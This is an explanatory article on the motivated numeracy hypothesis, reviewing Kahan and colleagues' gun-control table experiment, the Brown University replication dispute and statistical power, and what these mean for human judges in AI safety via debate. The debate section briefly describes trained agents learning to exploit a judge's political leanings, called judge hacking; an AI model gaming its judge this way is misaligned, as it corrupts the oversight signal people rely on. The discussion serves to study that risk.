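# Motivated numeracy and political sophistication: how well the findings have replicated, and what they mean for judges of AI debate

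## What is the claim, and why does it concern AI debate?

Motivated numeracy is a hypothesis in political psychology about how people read data on questions that divide the political parties. According to the hypothesis, people who are good with numbers use their skill selectively, when it helps them reach the answer that suits their side, and so disagree more with their political opponents than people who struggle with numbers do. The best-known evidence is an experiment in which Americans interpreted figures on gun control, reported in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017). Political scientists had earlier made a related claim about people who know a lot about politics.

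The hypothesis also bears on AI debate, a proposal in AI safety in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. If the judge is a person, it matters a lot whether cleverer people judge political questions more or less fairly.

### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

Motivated reasoning is reasoning that a person steers towards a conclusion they want to reach. The modern discussion starts from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), which separated accuracy goals, where a person wants the correct answer whatever it turns out to be, from directional goals, where they want one particular answer. Both are motives, so in a loose sense all reasoning is motivated. But most researchers keep the term for cases where the directional goal is stronger, according to *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller,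 2025), a review of the field. This narrower sense is the useful one here.

Kunda argued that people try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and reach the conclusion they want only if they succeed. Students who want to expect academic success, for example, may recall their past successes, pass over their failures, and then feel that they have weighed the matter honestly. The bias enters in the search for reasons, which suggests why ability might make it worse, since people who are better at finding reasons can justify more conclusions.

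Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning that aims to keep one's beliefs in line with those of one's group. Kahan and colleagues explain it by incentives. An ordinary citizen who is wrong about climate change isn't harmed by the error, because one person's opinion changes neither the climate nor the law. But a citizen who rejects the view that prevails among friends and colleagues can lose their trust, be stigmatized and even lose income. Holding the group's view is therefore in a person's interest, however able that person is. Kahan and colleagues think this happens on only a few subjects, where a position on a factual question has become a sign of which side one belongs to. Americans do not split by party over whether antibiotics work against bacteria, and Kahan and colleagues argue that on subjects like that, more scientific ability simply produces better beliefs.

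People can also favour a result because it fits their prior belief, meaning what they already thought about the factual question before seeing the evidence. Someone with decent grounds for thinking that gun bans reduce crime may reasonably suspect a single table that points the other way, whatever they wish were true. Kunda records that critics in the 1970s reinterpreted all the evidence for motivated reasoning along these lines. The problem remains, because Democrats and Republicans differ both in what they would like to be true and in what they already think is true. Kahan, in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, proposed an experimental design for telling the group motive apart from a truth-seeking use of evidence.

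The two measures of ability are numeracy and political sophistication. Numeracy is the ability and disposition to use numbers correctly, which researchers measure with a short test of word problems. Kahan and colleagues' subjects solved an average of 3.7 out of nine problems. Some problems have a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind, so scoring well requires a habit of checking as well as arithmetic. Political sophistication is how much a person knows about politics, and surveys usually measure it with factual questions about parties, offices and officeholders. A person can have one without the other, and many people who follow every election could not read a table of proportions. Claims about political sophistication tend to concern arguments rather than tables, and in particular disconfirmation bias, which means spending more effort on finding fault with arguments one disagrees with.

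### Two claims and one formula

The experiments on numeracy use a covariance task, in which participants judge from a two-by-two table of counts whether a treatment helped or harmed. In the gun-control version, the treatment is a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the four cells count the cities, with and without a ban, where crime rose or fell. Participants have to compare proportions, because the raw counts suggest the wrong answer. The experimenters choose the counts, so they can make the correct answer congenial (fitting the participant's political side) or uncongenial (going against it).

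It is easy to run two claims together at this point. One is that people read the table correctly more often when the correct answer is congenial. The size of that difference is the congeniality gap. The other, much bolder, is that the congeniality gap grows with numeracy, and this is the motivated numeracy effect. Statisticians call such a pattern an interaction: the size of one effect (here congeniality) depends on the value of another variable (here numeracy). Both claims fit in one formula:

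accuracy = a + b·z + c·g + d·z·g

Accuracy is the percentage of readers who answer correctly. The variable z is numeracy in standard deviations, so that z = 0 is an average reader and z = 1 is a reader who outscores roughly five people in six. The variable g is +1/2 when the correct answer is congenial and −1/2 when it is uncongenial. Putting in the two values of g gives two straight lines:

congenial: (a + c/2) + (b + d/2)·z

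uncongenial: (a − c/2) + (b − d/2)·z

The congeniality gap is the upper line minus the lower line, which is c + d·z. Here c is the gap for a reader of average numeracy, and d is how much the gap widens with each standard deviation in numeracy. There is a motivated numeracy effect if d is above zero. In the strong form of the effect, d = 2b, so the slope of the uncongenial line, b − d/2, is zero and numeracy doesn't help at all with uncongenial answers.

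The table illustrates the differences with invented numbers, where a = 50, b = 10, c = 20 and d varies. It compares readers one standard deviation below average with readers one standard deviation above.

| Value of d | Congenial answer, low → high numeracy | Uncongenial answer, low → high numeracy | Congeniality gap, low → high numeracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 (gap shrinks) | 55% → 65% | 25% → 55% | 30 → 10 points |
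| 0 (gap constant) | 50% → 70% | 30% → 50% | 20 → 20 points |
| 10 (gap grows) | 45% → 75% | 35% → 45% | 10 → 30 points |
| 20 (strong form, d = 2b) | 40% → 80% | 40% → 40% | 0 → 40 points |

The row with d = −10 shows what Kahan and colleagues expected if the view they set out to challenge, which they call the science comprehension thesis, were true. The thesis holds that people disagree about facts because they understand evidence poorly, so disagreement should fade as understanding improves. The researchers' own prediction was close to the bottom row. They chose the numbers in the study's table so that a quick reading gives the wrong answer. They expected readers who liked that answer to stop there, however numerate they were. Readers who disliked it would look again, but only the numerate ones would find the mistake. Numeracy would therefore help only when the correct answer was congenial.

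In every row of the table, the more numerate readers are right 60% of the time and the less numerate 40%, averaged over congenial and uncongenial answers. That average depends on b, not d. So even in its strong form, the motivated numeracy effect does not make able people worse at reading data. That would happen only if d were larger than 2b, and then only for uncongenial answers.

The formula is a simplification, since a straight line can exceed 100% and real accuracy cannot, but researchers do fit models of this kind. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) fitted one to data from a large American sample. They found a clear congeniality gap (c well above zero) but no sign that it grows with numeracy (d about zero). A logistic model, which keeps its predictions between 0 and 100%, gave the same result. Kahan and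 colleagues had found both c and d above zero, with a gap of 25 points among less numerate partisans and 45 among more numerate ones. Whether "the finding" replicated therefore depends on whether it means the gap itself or the gap's growth with numeracy.

### Three things called polarization

The word "polarization" causes a similar muddle, because researchers use it for at least three different things.

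In the gun-control experiment it means that two groups read the same data differently. Kahan and colleagues measured it as the difference in accuracy between liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans who saw the same table. When the table shows that the ban worked, the correct answer is congenial to the Democrats and uncongenial to the Republicans, and when it shows that the ban failed, the reverse is true. Averaged over the two tables, the partisan difference therefore equals the congeniality gap, which is the difference in accuracy between people who find the correct answer congenial and people who find it uncongenial.

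Psychologists also speak of polarization when attitudes move apart after people see evidence. Suppose two people rate their support for a gun ban at 4 and 6 out of 10, read the same mixed set of studies, and then rate it at 3 and 7. To show this, a researcher has to measure attitudes before and after people see the evidence. The covariance task provides neither measurement, since participants report only what a table shows. A Democrat and a Republican can disagree about the table without changing their opinions, or agree about it and still move apart because one of them decides the study was bad.

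In survey research, polarization is a gap between groups at one moment, such as the larger share of Democrats than Republicans who believe that humans are warming the climate. *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, the companion to Kahan's essay, points out that the people who score highest on tests of reflective reasoning are the furthest apart on climate change and on whether gun control works. Kahan and colleagues cite such surveys in support of their experiment, and the surveys are consistent with it, but they are weak support. Knowledgeable people may know better which position belongs to their party, or may follow different news, and either would widen the gap without anyone misreading evidence. Kahan and colleagues themselves remark that working out what one's own group believes takes basic cultural competence and no skill with evidence.

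These can occur in any combination, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The one about reading the same material differently matters most directly for choosing judges, because two judges of a debate read the same transcript.

### Why a judge's politics matter in AI debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AI agents each state an answer to the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training rewards the winner. In one example, the agents are asked where the judge should go on holiday, and one says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the second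 replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge can follow this exchange without having thought of passports beforehand. The method depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". To save human time, Irving and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates, in which case it would learn the human judges' habits. In current experiments, the judge is often a weaker language model from the start.

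When a question has a known answer, researchers can check the judge's verdict. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, could report that debate moved human judges towards the truth because they had picked scientific and technological topics on which they knew the truth. But people need debate most when nobody knows the answer. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the example of asking which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial. On such questions, the judge's verdict is the only training signal. If the judge leans towards one political party, the agent arguing for that party's answer wins more often, training rewards it for doing so, and no later test exposes the mistake. Irving and colleagues ask whether any argument from the other agent will help if one agent opens with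 a falsehood that the judge already believes. Agents trained this way may also learn to look for such weaknesses in the judge, which Carro and colleagues call judge hacking.

An obvious remedy is to find better judges. Irving and colleagues suggest giving more weight to people who judge well. They mention cognitive ability and open-mindedness as possible tests, because earlier research found that these traits partly predict how much people's prior beliefs affect their view of an argument. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) also conjectures that debate may correct the errors of judges above some threshold of ability and magnify the errors of judges below it. If so, designers should recruit the most able judges available.

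If the motivated numeracy effect is real and carries over to debates, it complicates that advice for political questions. In the bottom row of the table, when the true answer suits the Democrats, judges of low numeracy get it right 40% of the time whatever their party. Among highly numerate judges, Democrats get it right 80% of the time and Republicans still only 40%. The highly numerate panel is more accurate on average, but its verdict depends on how many Democrats and Republicans sit on it. These percentages shouldn't be applied to debates, where an opponent can point out that the judge compared the wrong numbers. But the effect of recruiting abler judges on the congeniality gap still depends on d. If d is zero, abler judges are more accurate by the same amount in both parties, and the gap stays the same.

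## How did the gun-control experiment work, and what did it find?

Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters, Erica Cantrell Dawson and Paul Slovic collected their data online in April and May 2013, circulated a working paper that September and published the article in 2017. The polling firm YouGov recruited 1,111 American adults, of whom 36% called themselves Democrats, 28% Republicans and 30% independents, though conservatives (38%) outnumbered liberals (26%). Each participant answered questions about politics, took a numeracy test and interpreted one of four versions of a table, only two of which were about guns. The main finding therefore depends on one answer per person.

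### Who counted as numerate, and who as partisan

The numeracy test had nine word problems. Eight came from a standard short scale, which included two of the three items on the cognitive reflection test, whose problems each have a tempting wrong answer. The researchers added the third item to better measure people's habit of checking their answers. Participants averaged 3.7 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 2.1. Five correct answers put a participant at about the 75th percentile and seven at about the 90th, so "highly numerate" in this experiment means roughly the top tenth.

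Participants placed themselves on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican and a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, and the researchers combined the two into one left-right score. In the graphs of the raw answers, "liberal Democrat" means anyone left of the average score, including moderates and independents. In the statistical model, "liberal Democrat" and "conservative Republican" mean people one standard deviation to the left and right of the average.

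The score is a proxy for membership in a group whose good opinion matters to you, which is what the theory is about. Kahan concedes in *Key Insight*, a note on the website of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, that few people define themselves by ideological groups. He still thinks politics is a decent proxy, because people who share friends and communities tend to share politically significant values. Kahan and colleagues also measured cultural values and remark that this measure produced the same pattern more strongly, but they give no figures.

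### One table, four versions

In the skin-cream version, participants read that medical researchers had developed a new cream for rashes. The text warned them that new treatments sometimes make rashes worse, and that rashes get better or worse on their own. Some patients had used the cream for two weeks and others had not. The invented results looked like this:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
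|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants then chose between two statements: people who used the cream were more likely to get better than people who didn't, or they were more likely to get worse.

Answering correctly takes two divisions. The cream group has 223 + 75 = 298 patients, and 223/298 = 74.8% of them got better. The other group has 107 + 21 = 128 patients, and 107/128 = 83.6% of them got better. Patients who didn't use the cream were almost nine percentage points more likely to get better, so the correct answer is that people who used it were more likely to get worse. The original table, which Big Think's *The Smarter We Are, the Dumber About the Facts We Can Be* reprinted, has no row totals, so readers had to calculate them. A classroom adaptation for statistics students, *Conditional probability experiment*,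 includes the totals.

Most people don't calculate the recovery rates. Earlier research had found two common shortcuts, and Kahan and colleagues chose the four numbers so that both would give the wrong answer. One is to compare the top two cells. The cream seems to work because far more of its users got better (223) than got worse (75), but this ignores the patients without cream, who recovered at an even higher rate. The other is to compare the left two cells. More people recovered with the cream (223) than without it (107), but the cream group was more than twice as large. If its members had recovered at the same rate as the patients without cream, about 249 would have recovered instead of 223.

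Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, call these shortcuts "garden paths". They link the errors to what researchers on mathematics learning call whole number bias, the habit of judging a fraction by the size of the numbers in it. For instance, people may think that 4/12 is larger than 2/3. Adults make this mistake even after years of schooling, and mathematicians sometimes do too.

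A correct answer doesn't necessarily show that someone reasoned correctly, though. Someone who compares only the two right-hand cells sees that 75 cream users got worse, compared with 21 non-users, and picks the correct statement without comparing the rates. Someone who guesses is right half the time.

The second skin-cream version has the same four numbers in the same cells, but the column headings are swapped, so 223 and 107 are now the numbers of patients who got worse. In the cream group 74.8% got worse, compared with 83.6% in the other group, so the cream helped. The arithmetic is the same as in the first version, but the correct answer is reversed, and so are the answers that the shortcuts produce.

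In the other two versions, participants read that a city government was deciding whether to ban private citizens from carrying concealed handguns in public. Officials were unsure whether a ban would reduce crime, by cutting the number of people with weapons, or increase it, by making it harder for law-abiding citizens to defend themselves. Researchers had compared cities that had recently passed such a ban with cities that had not, and counted the cities in each group where crime rose and where it fell over the next year. The counts were again 223, 75, 107 and 21.

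| Version | Heading above 223 and 107 | Answer from either shortcut | Correct answer | Correct answer is congenial to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cream | Rash got better | Cream helps | Cream harms | Neither side |
| Skin cream | Rash got worse | Cream harms | Cream helps | Neither side |
| Gun ban | Crime decreased | Ban cuts crime | Ban raises crime | Conservative Republicans |
| Gun ban | Crime increased | Ban raises crime | Ban cuts crime | Liberal Democrats |

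Each participant saw only one version. The swap helps separate the effect of politics from differences in arithmetic skill. If Republicans were better at arithmetic, they would beat Democrats on both gun tables. But if each side does better on the table whose result fits its politics, a difference in arithmetic skill can't be the reason, because both tables need the same arithmetic.

### What the two theses predicted

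Kahan and colleagues set up the experiment as a contest between two explanations of why the public argues about facts that scientists can investigate.

According to the science comprehension thesis, public conflict over scientific evidence comes from weak understanding of science, which fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) makes worse. Many scholars had attributed political bias to System 1. If they were right, people who readily switch to slow, deliberate thinking (System 2) should be less biased. The numeracy test partly measures that readiness, so numerate participants should do better even on the gun table whose result they disliked. The thesis therefore predicted that the gap between political sides would shrink as numeracy rose.

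The identity-protective cognition thesis attributes the problem to group conflict, which leads people to use sound reasoning for ends other than accuracy. It therefore predicts that liberal Democrats at every level of numeracy will misread the table with 223 under "crime decreased", where the quick answer is that the ban works. When 223 is under "crime increased", only the numerate among them should find the correct answer. The predictions for the two tables are reversed for conservative Republicans, and the partisan gap should grow with numeracy on both tables.

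Both theses predicted that numeracy would help people interpret the skin-cream tables, and the researchers expected some partisan gap on the gun tables under either one. Neither thesis predicted a gap that stays the same size at every level of numeracy, a possibility that has turned out to matter. That result would count against the science comprehension thesis as the researchers set it out, but it would not support the bolder claim that numeracy widens the gap.

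### How people answered

The task was very hard, and 59% of participants across all four versions chose the wrong answer. People who simply guessed would have been wrong about half the time, so the shortcuts must have misled many participants.

Higher numeracy helped participants read the skin-cream table, but only near the top of the scale. Of those who solved at least four of the nine numeracy problems, 48% read the table correctly, compared with 75% of those who solved at least seven. Only 57% of this top group read the gun tables correctly.

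Kahan and colleagues interpreted their graphs as showing that numeracy made little difference to accuracy until subjects got somewhere between five and seven answers right on the numeracy test, and then began to help. The partisan gap on the gun tables did not begin at that threshold. Democrats and Republicans already differed clearly at low and middle scores, and the gap was largest at the highest scores. On the skin-cream tables, the two parties' curves had the same shape throughout.

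### The regression

To measure these patterns, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of variables into a probability. The variables included numeracy, politics, the version of the table, and products of these, which let the effect of one depend on another. They also included the square of numeracy, because a curve fitted better than a straight line.

The published coefficients reduce to one equation for each gun table. Let z be numeracy in standard deviations, as before, and let r be politics in standard deviations, with +1 for a conservative Republican and −1 for a liberal Democrat. Then:

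correct answer "ban cuts crime": L = −0.96 − 0.01z + 0.31z² − 0.64r − 0.33z·r

correct answer "ban raises crime": L = 0.11 + 0.45z + 0.64r + 0.21z·r

The probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−L)), where L is the log-odds. When the column headings swap, the coefficient on r (conservatism) alone changes from −0.64 to +0.64. This is the congeniality gap, since being conservative lowers the log-odds of a correct answer on one table and raises them by the same amount on the other. The coefficient on z·r, where z is numeracy, also changes sign, from −0.33 to +0.21. This is the motivated numeracy effect, because it makes politics matter more as numeracy rises.

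Take a liberal Democrat with seven correct answers who sees the table where the ban cuts crime. Seven is 1.57 standard deviations above the average, so L = −0.96 − 0.02 + 0.77 + 0.64 + 0.52 = 0.95, and the probability is 72%. The same calculation for the other cases gives these figures:

| Correct answer | Reader | Numeracy score 3 | Numeracy score 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban cuts crime | Liberal Democrat (congenial) | 40% | 72% |
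| Ban cuts crime | Conservative Republican (uncongenial) | 19% | 20% |
| Ban raises crime | Conservative Republican (congenial) | 63% | 86% |
| Ban raises crime | Liberal Democrat (uncongenial) | 35% | 46% |

For the skin cream problem, the model's estimated chance that partisans of either side read the data correctly is between 26% and 37% at a numeracy score of three, and between 60% and 66% at a score of seven.

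The gap grew with numeracy because more numerate partisans were right more often when the correct answer suited their politics. When it didn't, they did no worse than less numerate partisans, and if anything slightly better. This is much less alarming than the headline "smarter people are more biased" suggests.

Kahan and colleagues warn that the coefficients of such a model are hard to interpret one at a time. They therefore ran a simulation, which draws many plausible sets of coefficients, works out the probabilities for each set, and measures how much the answers vary. The results are averages with a 95% margin of error. (The article prints them with percentage signs, but in the 2013 working paper Kahan and colleagues make clear that they are percentage points.)

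The congeniality gap was 25 points (±10) for low-numeracy partisans and 45 points (±14) for high-numeracy partisans. The motivated numeracy effect is the difference between those gaps, 20 points (±16), so the results are consistent with an effect anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

The label "low numeracy" can mislead, because a score of three is only a third of a standard deviation below the average. The comparison is between fairly ordinary people and the top tenth. The two scores are 1.9 standard deviations apart, so a 20-point difference means that the gap grows by about 10 points per standard deviation. This growth rate is d in the accuracy formula, and its plausible range is 2 to 19. The best estimate is thus well below the strong form of the effect, in which numeracy does not improve accuracy at all when the correct answer is uncongenial.

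The evidence for that strong form is weaker than the article suggests. When the correct answer was congenial, liberal Democrats with a numeracy score of seven were 32 percentage points (±20) more likely to identify it than those with a score of three. For conservative Republicans, the difference was 21 points (±16). When the correct answer was uncongenial, the differences were 11 points (±20) for the Democrats and 3 points (±16) for the Republicans. Kahan and colleagues describe these last two differences as no meaningful advantage, relying on the size of their sample to treat a non-significant result as the absence of an effect. But the margins are too wide for that. The Democrats' result is compatible with anything from a 9-point loss to a 31-point gain, which is almost as large as their gain when the answer was congenial.

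The researchers ruled out the possibility that all partisans ignored the table and chose their party's answer. If they had, low-numeracy partisans would have been as accurate as high-numeracy ones whenever the party's answer was correct, but they were much less accurate. Some partisans may still have done so. A 25-point gap among people who mostly couldn't solve the problem is about what we would see if a quarter of them chose their party's answer and the rest ignored politics.

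### Why being wrong can pay

Kahan and colleagues call it rational to read evidence to suit one's group, because a citizen's opinion cannot change the crime rate but can lose that citizen friends. They argue that whether a way of thinking is irrational depends on what the person is trying to achieve. By that standard, a person who reasons to stay on good terms with a group, and succeeds, has reasoned well. They call this expressive rationality, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and others.

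This puts the researchers at odds with the usual account of cognitive biases, in which people save effort by relying on rules of thumb that work fairly well but sometimes lead to mistakes. If partisan reading were that kind of mistake, better reasoners should do it less. The researchers instead interpret their result as a sign that partisan reading serves the reader's interests, which would lead better reasoners to do it more.

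Reading evidence this way can be rational for each person and still bad for everyone. If all citizens do it, a democracy will be slow to agree on facts that affect them all, and no single citizen can improve matters by reading more honestly. The researchers compare this to the tragedy of the commons, where herders ruin a shared pasture although each acts sensibly. For the same reason, they doubt that better science teaching would end such disputes, and they reject handing the decisions to experts insulated from politics. They propose instead to keep positions on factual questions from becoming badges of group membership.

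The experiment bears on this argument only indirectly. Participants didn't risk losing friends over their answers, because they filled in a survey firm's questionnaire online, where no friend or colleague would see their choices, and the question was about the contents of a table rather than gun policy. The theory could still be right if partisan reading is a habit that people carry into settings where it brings no benefit, and the researchers describe it as a kind of psychological self-defence. But they didn't measure what any participant had to lose by disagreeing with their group, so the experiment can't show that people with more at stake were more biased.

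### Loyalty or expectation?

The researchers also didn't ask participants what they already believed about gun bans, so prior belief could explain the result as well as group loyalty could. For example, a numerate Republican might not care what other Republicans think, but have concluded from reading about crime that bans backfire. If a quick look at one of the tables suggests that a ban works, she is surprised, so she checks the figures and finds that her first reading was wrong. She doesn't check when the quick look agrees with what she expected. Her answers would match the identity-protective thesis exactly, even though she wasn't protecting her identity.

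The skin-cream tables can't show whether party loyalty or prior belief causes the gap. They show that the two sides are about equally good at the arithmetic, but people have neither party loyalties nor firm expectations about an invented cream, so switching from guns to cream removes both possible causes at once. *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021) argues that experiments of this kind often confound political identity with prior factual beliefs. Stagnaro and colleagues explain that, in that case, the gap might grow with numeracy because numerate people defer more to what they already believe, rather than to their group.

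A person of average numeracy and average politics was 26 percentage points (±12) more likely to read the table correctly when it showed that the ban raised crime than when it showed that the ban cut crime. Kahan and colleagues hadn't predicted this difference, which is larger than the motivated numeracy effect. They suggest that many people on both sides strongly expected a gun ban not to work, and they point to earlier research in which such expectations made people rely more on mental shortcuts.

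That guess is plausible, but it explains the result by prior beliefs, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the analysis. If prior beliefs can move accuracy by 26 points when both parties share them, they could also produce a gap between the parties when their beliefs differ. And if many Democrats expected the ban to fail, then "ban cuts crime", which the analysis counts as congenial to Democrats, contradicted what those Democrats believed.

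The 2013 experiment could easily have asked participants what they already believed about gun control, but it didn't, so no reanalysis of its data can separate the effect of that belief from the effect of political loyalty. Yu and Opfer did ask their participants, before showing them any data, to rate whether gun control was likely to decrease or increase crime, on a scale from −100 to 100. The answers averaged 5, with a standard deviation of 61, which looks more like division than a shared expectation that gun control fails. But theirs was a different and more Democratic sample, eight years later, so it can't settle what people thought in 2013.

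## How many participants does a test of the claim need?

The first dispute over the motivated numeracy effect was about sample size. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, gave students at Brown University problems like the gun-control one. The students read data more accurately when the correct answer matched their views, but the gap was no larger among the more numerate students. Ballarini and Sloman wrote in their abstract that they had "failed to replicate" the effect. Kahan replied that the study was too small to justify that claim. He was right, though sample size also limits what his own experiment can establish.

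### The Brown University study

Seventy-six undergraduates took part for course credit. Each interpreted the results of nine invented studies, six on political subjects such as gun control, affirmative action and anti-bias training for the police, and three on neutral subjects such as a rash cream. Three of the results were shown as tables, three as histograms and three as scatterplots. As in the original experiment, swapping the labels reversed the correct answer, and the version each student saw was random.

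Ballarini and Sloman tested two possible explanations for why numerate people might misread uncongenial data. If people choose whichever method gives the answer they want, showing them the correct method beside the shortcuts shouldn't help, and might even make the less numerate as biased as the numerate. If instead an agreeable first impression stops people from noticing that they need to check, a side-by-side comparison should alert them. So some of the students, chosen at random, first had to pick the best of several competing readings of the data, and then gave their answer on a separate page. For tables and histograms, two of the readings described the common shortcuts and one correctly compared the ratios.

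The researchers dropped the scatterplot problems because 91% to 99% of students read each one correctly, which left little room for differences. They also dropped a problem about a coal tax, on which few students had strong opinions, and excluded 21 students who by chance had not seen all three kinds of result (neutral, congenial and uncongenial). That left 206 answers from 55 students. "High numeracy" here means at least seven correct answers out of nine on the numeracy test.

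| Group | Correct, without readings | Correct, with readings | Congeniality gap, without readings | Congeniality gap, with readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High numeracy | 43% | 68% | 25 points | 3 points |
| Low numeracy | 28% | 13% | 26 points | 11 points |

Without the competing readings, the gap was almost identical in the two groups. With them, the highly numerate students improved a lot and their gap nearly vanished. If that result is sound, it suggests that these students could already use the correct method but hadn't seen the need for it. It would also matter for AI debate, because judges there hear competing readings before they decide.

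There are reasons for doubt, though. Among the highly numerate students who saw the readings, 32% reported suspicions about the study, and some guessed it was about bias. The students also took the numeracy test last, and Ballarini and Sloman suggest that weighing the readings may have made some of them think more analytically. If so, the readings may have moved some students into the high-numeracy group, and the two high-numeracy groups aren't strictly comparable.

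The less numerate students did worse with the readings than without them. Their gap also shrank, but their accuracy was only 13%, which left little room for a large gap.

### Was it a replication?

Kahan emailed the two researchers in August 2017, and *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reproduces the exchange. Kahan complained that their study differed from his in its number of participants and in how much they varied in numeracy and politics. He said casual readers would see the abstract and conclude that his finding had collapsed, and he asked the researchers to take the words "failed replication" out of the paper.

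Kahan and Peters also wrote a working paper in reply, *Rumors of the "Non-Replication" of the "Motivated Numeracy Effect" are Greatly Exaggerated* (2017). According to the abstract on the Cultural Cognition Project's website, the main defect of the Brown study was its lack of statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Kahan and Peters also reported their own successful replication. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, report that it had 1,596 participants and remark that replications by other labs are more persuasive.

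Mark Brandt, a psychologist who had co-written a guide to convincing replications, criticized the Brown study in a guest post on the same website. The original sample was large and representative of Americans, whereas Ballarini and Sloman used a convenience sample, meaning people who are easy to recruit. Only 1% of the Brown students called themselves conservative, and 5% at least leaned Republican. Brandt pointed out that researchers can't test a claim about conservatives, or about people who are bad with numbers, if hardly any take part.

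An almost entirely liberal sample causes a further problem, because the congenial answer is the same for nearly everyone. In all three political problems that Ballarini and Sloman analysed, that answer was that the policy had worked. Any general tendency to find one direction easier to read then looks like political bias, or hides it. This could easily have happened with the original gun tables, where people of average numeracy and average politics did much better when the table showed that the ban raised crime. The regression for that experiment implies a gap of only five points for liberal Democrats with a numeracy score of three and 44 points for conservative Republicans with the same score, so a sample of one party would have given a badly misleading estimate of the gap.

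The complaint about numeracy is partly fair. The students averaged 6.25 correct answers out of nine, compared with 3.7 in the original sample, though the two tests overlapped but weren't identical. The "low" group therefore included people who would have counted as good with numbers among Americans generally. But the scores of students who saw no competing readings varied nearly as much as in the original, with a standard deviation of 1.75 compared with 2.1.

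Sloman first conceded that "we didn't fail to replicate any specific study of yours" and that "conceptual replication" would have been a better term. Ballarini agreed that they should have used another word and thought differences between the studies probably explained the null result. When Kahan pressed for a correction, Sloman refused, writing that the proceedings were already in print and that he stood by the report. He argued that the effects they found were systematic and that having each student solve several problems made up for the small number of students. He also wrote that they had "found the opposite" of Kahan's pattern, which is hard to reconcile with gaps of 25 and 26 points.

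Gelman agreed with Kahan about the wording and thought the Brown data might be too noisy to support much of a conclusion. Ballarini and Sloman had given a similar caveat in their discussion section, though not in their abstract. They compared their 55 participants with Kahan's 1,111 and acknowledged that their sample might be too small to detect the effect.

### How precisely a study can estimate the effect

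How small is too small depends on how precisely a study can estimate d, the growth in the congeniality gap for each standard deviation of numeracy. In the accuracy formula, d is the coefficient on z·g. When a variable is unrelated to the others in a regression, the standard error of its coefficient, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

SE = σ / (s·√N)

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome around the model's predictions, s is the standard deviation of the variable and N is the number of participants.

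An answer is either right or wrong. If people are right with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is 50%. It is still 0.46 when p is 30%, so the exact accuracy hardly matters. The variable z·g has a standard deviation of 0.5, because z, the numeracy score, has a standard deviation of 1, and g, which is +1/2 or −1/2, only halves it and sometimes flips its sign. So the two halves cancel:

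SE(d) = 0.5 / (0.5·√N) = 1/√N

Researchers usually want 80% power. By the usual standard, an estimate is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates follow a bell curve around the true value, and 80% of them are above the point 0.84 standard errors below the true value. So for 80% of estimates to be significant, the true d has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero, or 2.8/√N.

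Only half of Kahan's participants saw a gun table, so N is about 555, not 1,111. The standard error is then 0.042, and 80% power requires a d of about 0.12, or 12 percentage points per standard deviation of numeracy. The published estimate was about 10 points. The article's margin of error, ±16 points across 1.9 standard deviations of numeracy, implies a standard error of about 4.3 points per standard deviation, close to the formula's 4.2.

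With 2,355 people, the standard error falls to about 0.02 and the d needed for 80% power falls to about 0.06. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people. Detecting a d of 0.10 takes about 780 people who see political data, and detecting a d of 0.05 takes about 3,100.

The congeniality gap is much easier to detect than its growth with numeracy. The gap's standard error is also 1/√N, but in the original experiment the gap was about 28 points for a partisan of average numeracy. Detecting a gap that large with 80% power takes about 100 people. A small study can therefore easily find the gap but no clear growth, whether or not the growth is real.

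The number of participants needed also depends on how much their numeracy varies. If the standard deviation of scores in a group of students is half that of the general public, the gap grows half as much per standard deviation, and researchers need four times as many people to detect the growth.

Sloman is right that extra answers from the same person help. A student who solves three political problems gives a better estimate of that student's own gap than one who solves a single problem, and d concerns how those gaps vary with numeracy. Brandt's argument that extra answers can't make up for having few people when the question is about differences between people is therefore a little too strong. But the gain is limited. The degrees of freedom that Ballarini and Sloman report imply that their test of the interaction used only the 27 students who saw no competing readings, who gave at most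 81 answers at three political problems each. Even if we treat these as 81 separate people, the standard error is 11 points, and d would have to be 31 points for the test to have 80% power.

The next table applies the formula to several studies. For Kahan and Peters's replication, it assumes that half of the participants saw political data, as in the original study. Connor and colleagues had planned for 1,600 participants but could afford only 746, about half of whom saw political data.

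| Study | People with political data | Standard error of d | d needed for 80% power | Power if d is 10 points | Power if d is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballarini and Sloman | 81 at most | 11 points | 31 points | 15% | 7% |
| Connor and colleagues | 373 | 5 points | 14 points | 49% | 16% |
| Kahan and colleagues | 555 | 4 points | 12 points | 65% | 22% |
| Kahan and Peters | 798 | 4 points | 10 points | 81% | 29% |
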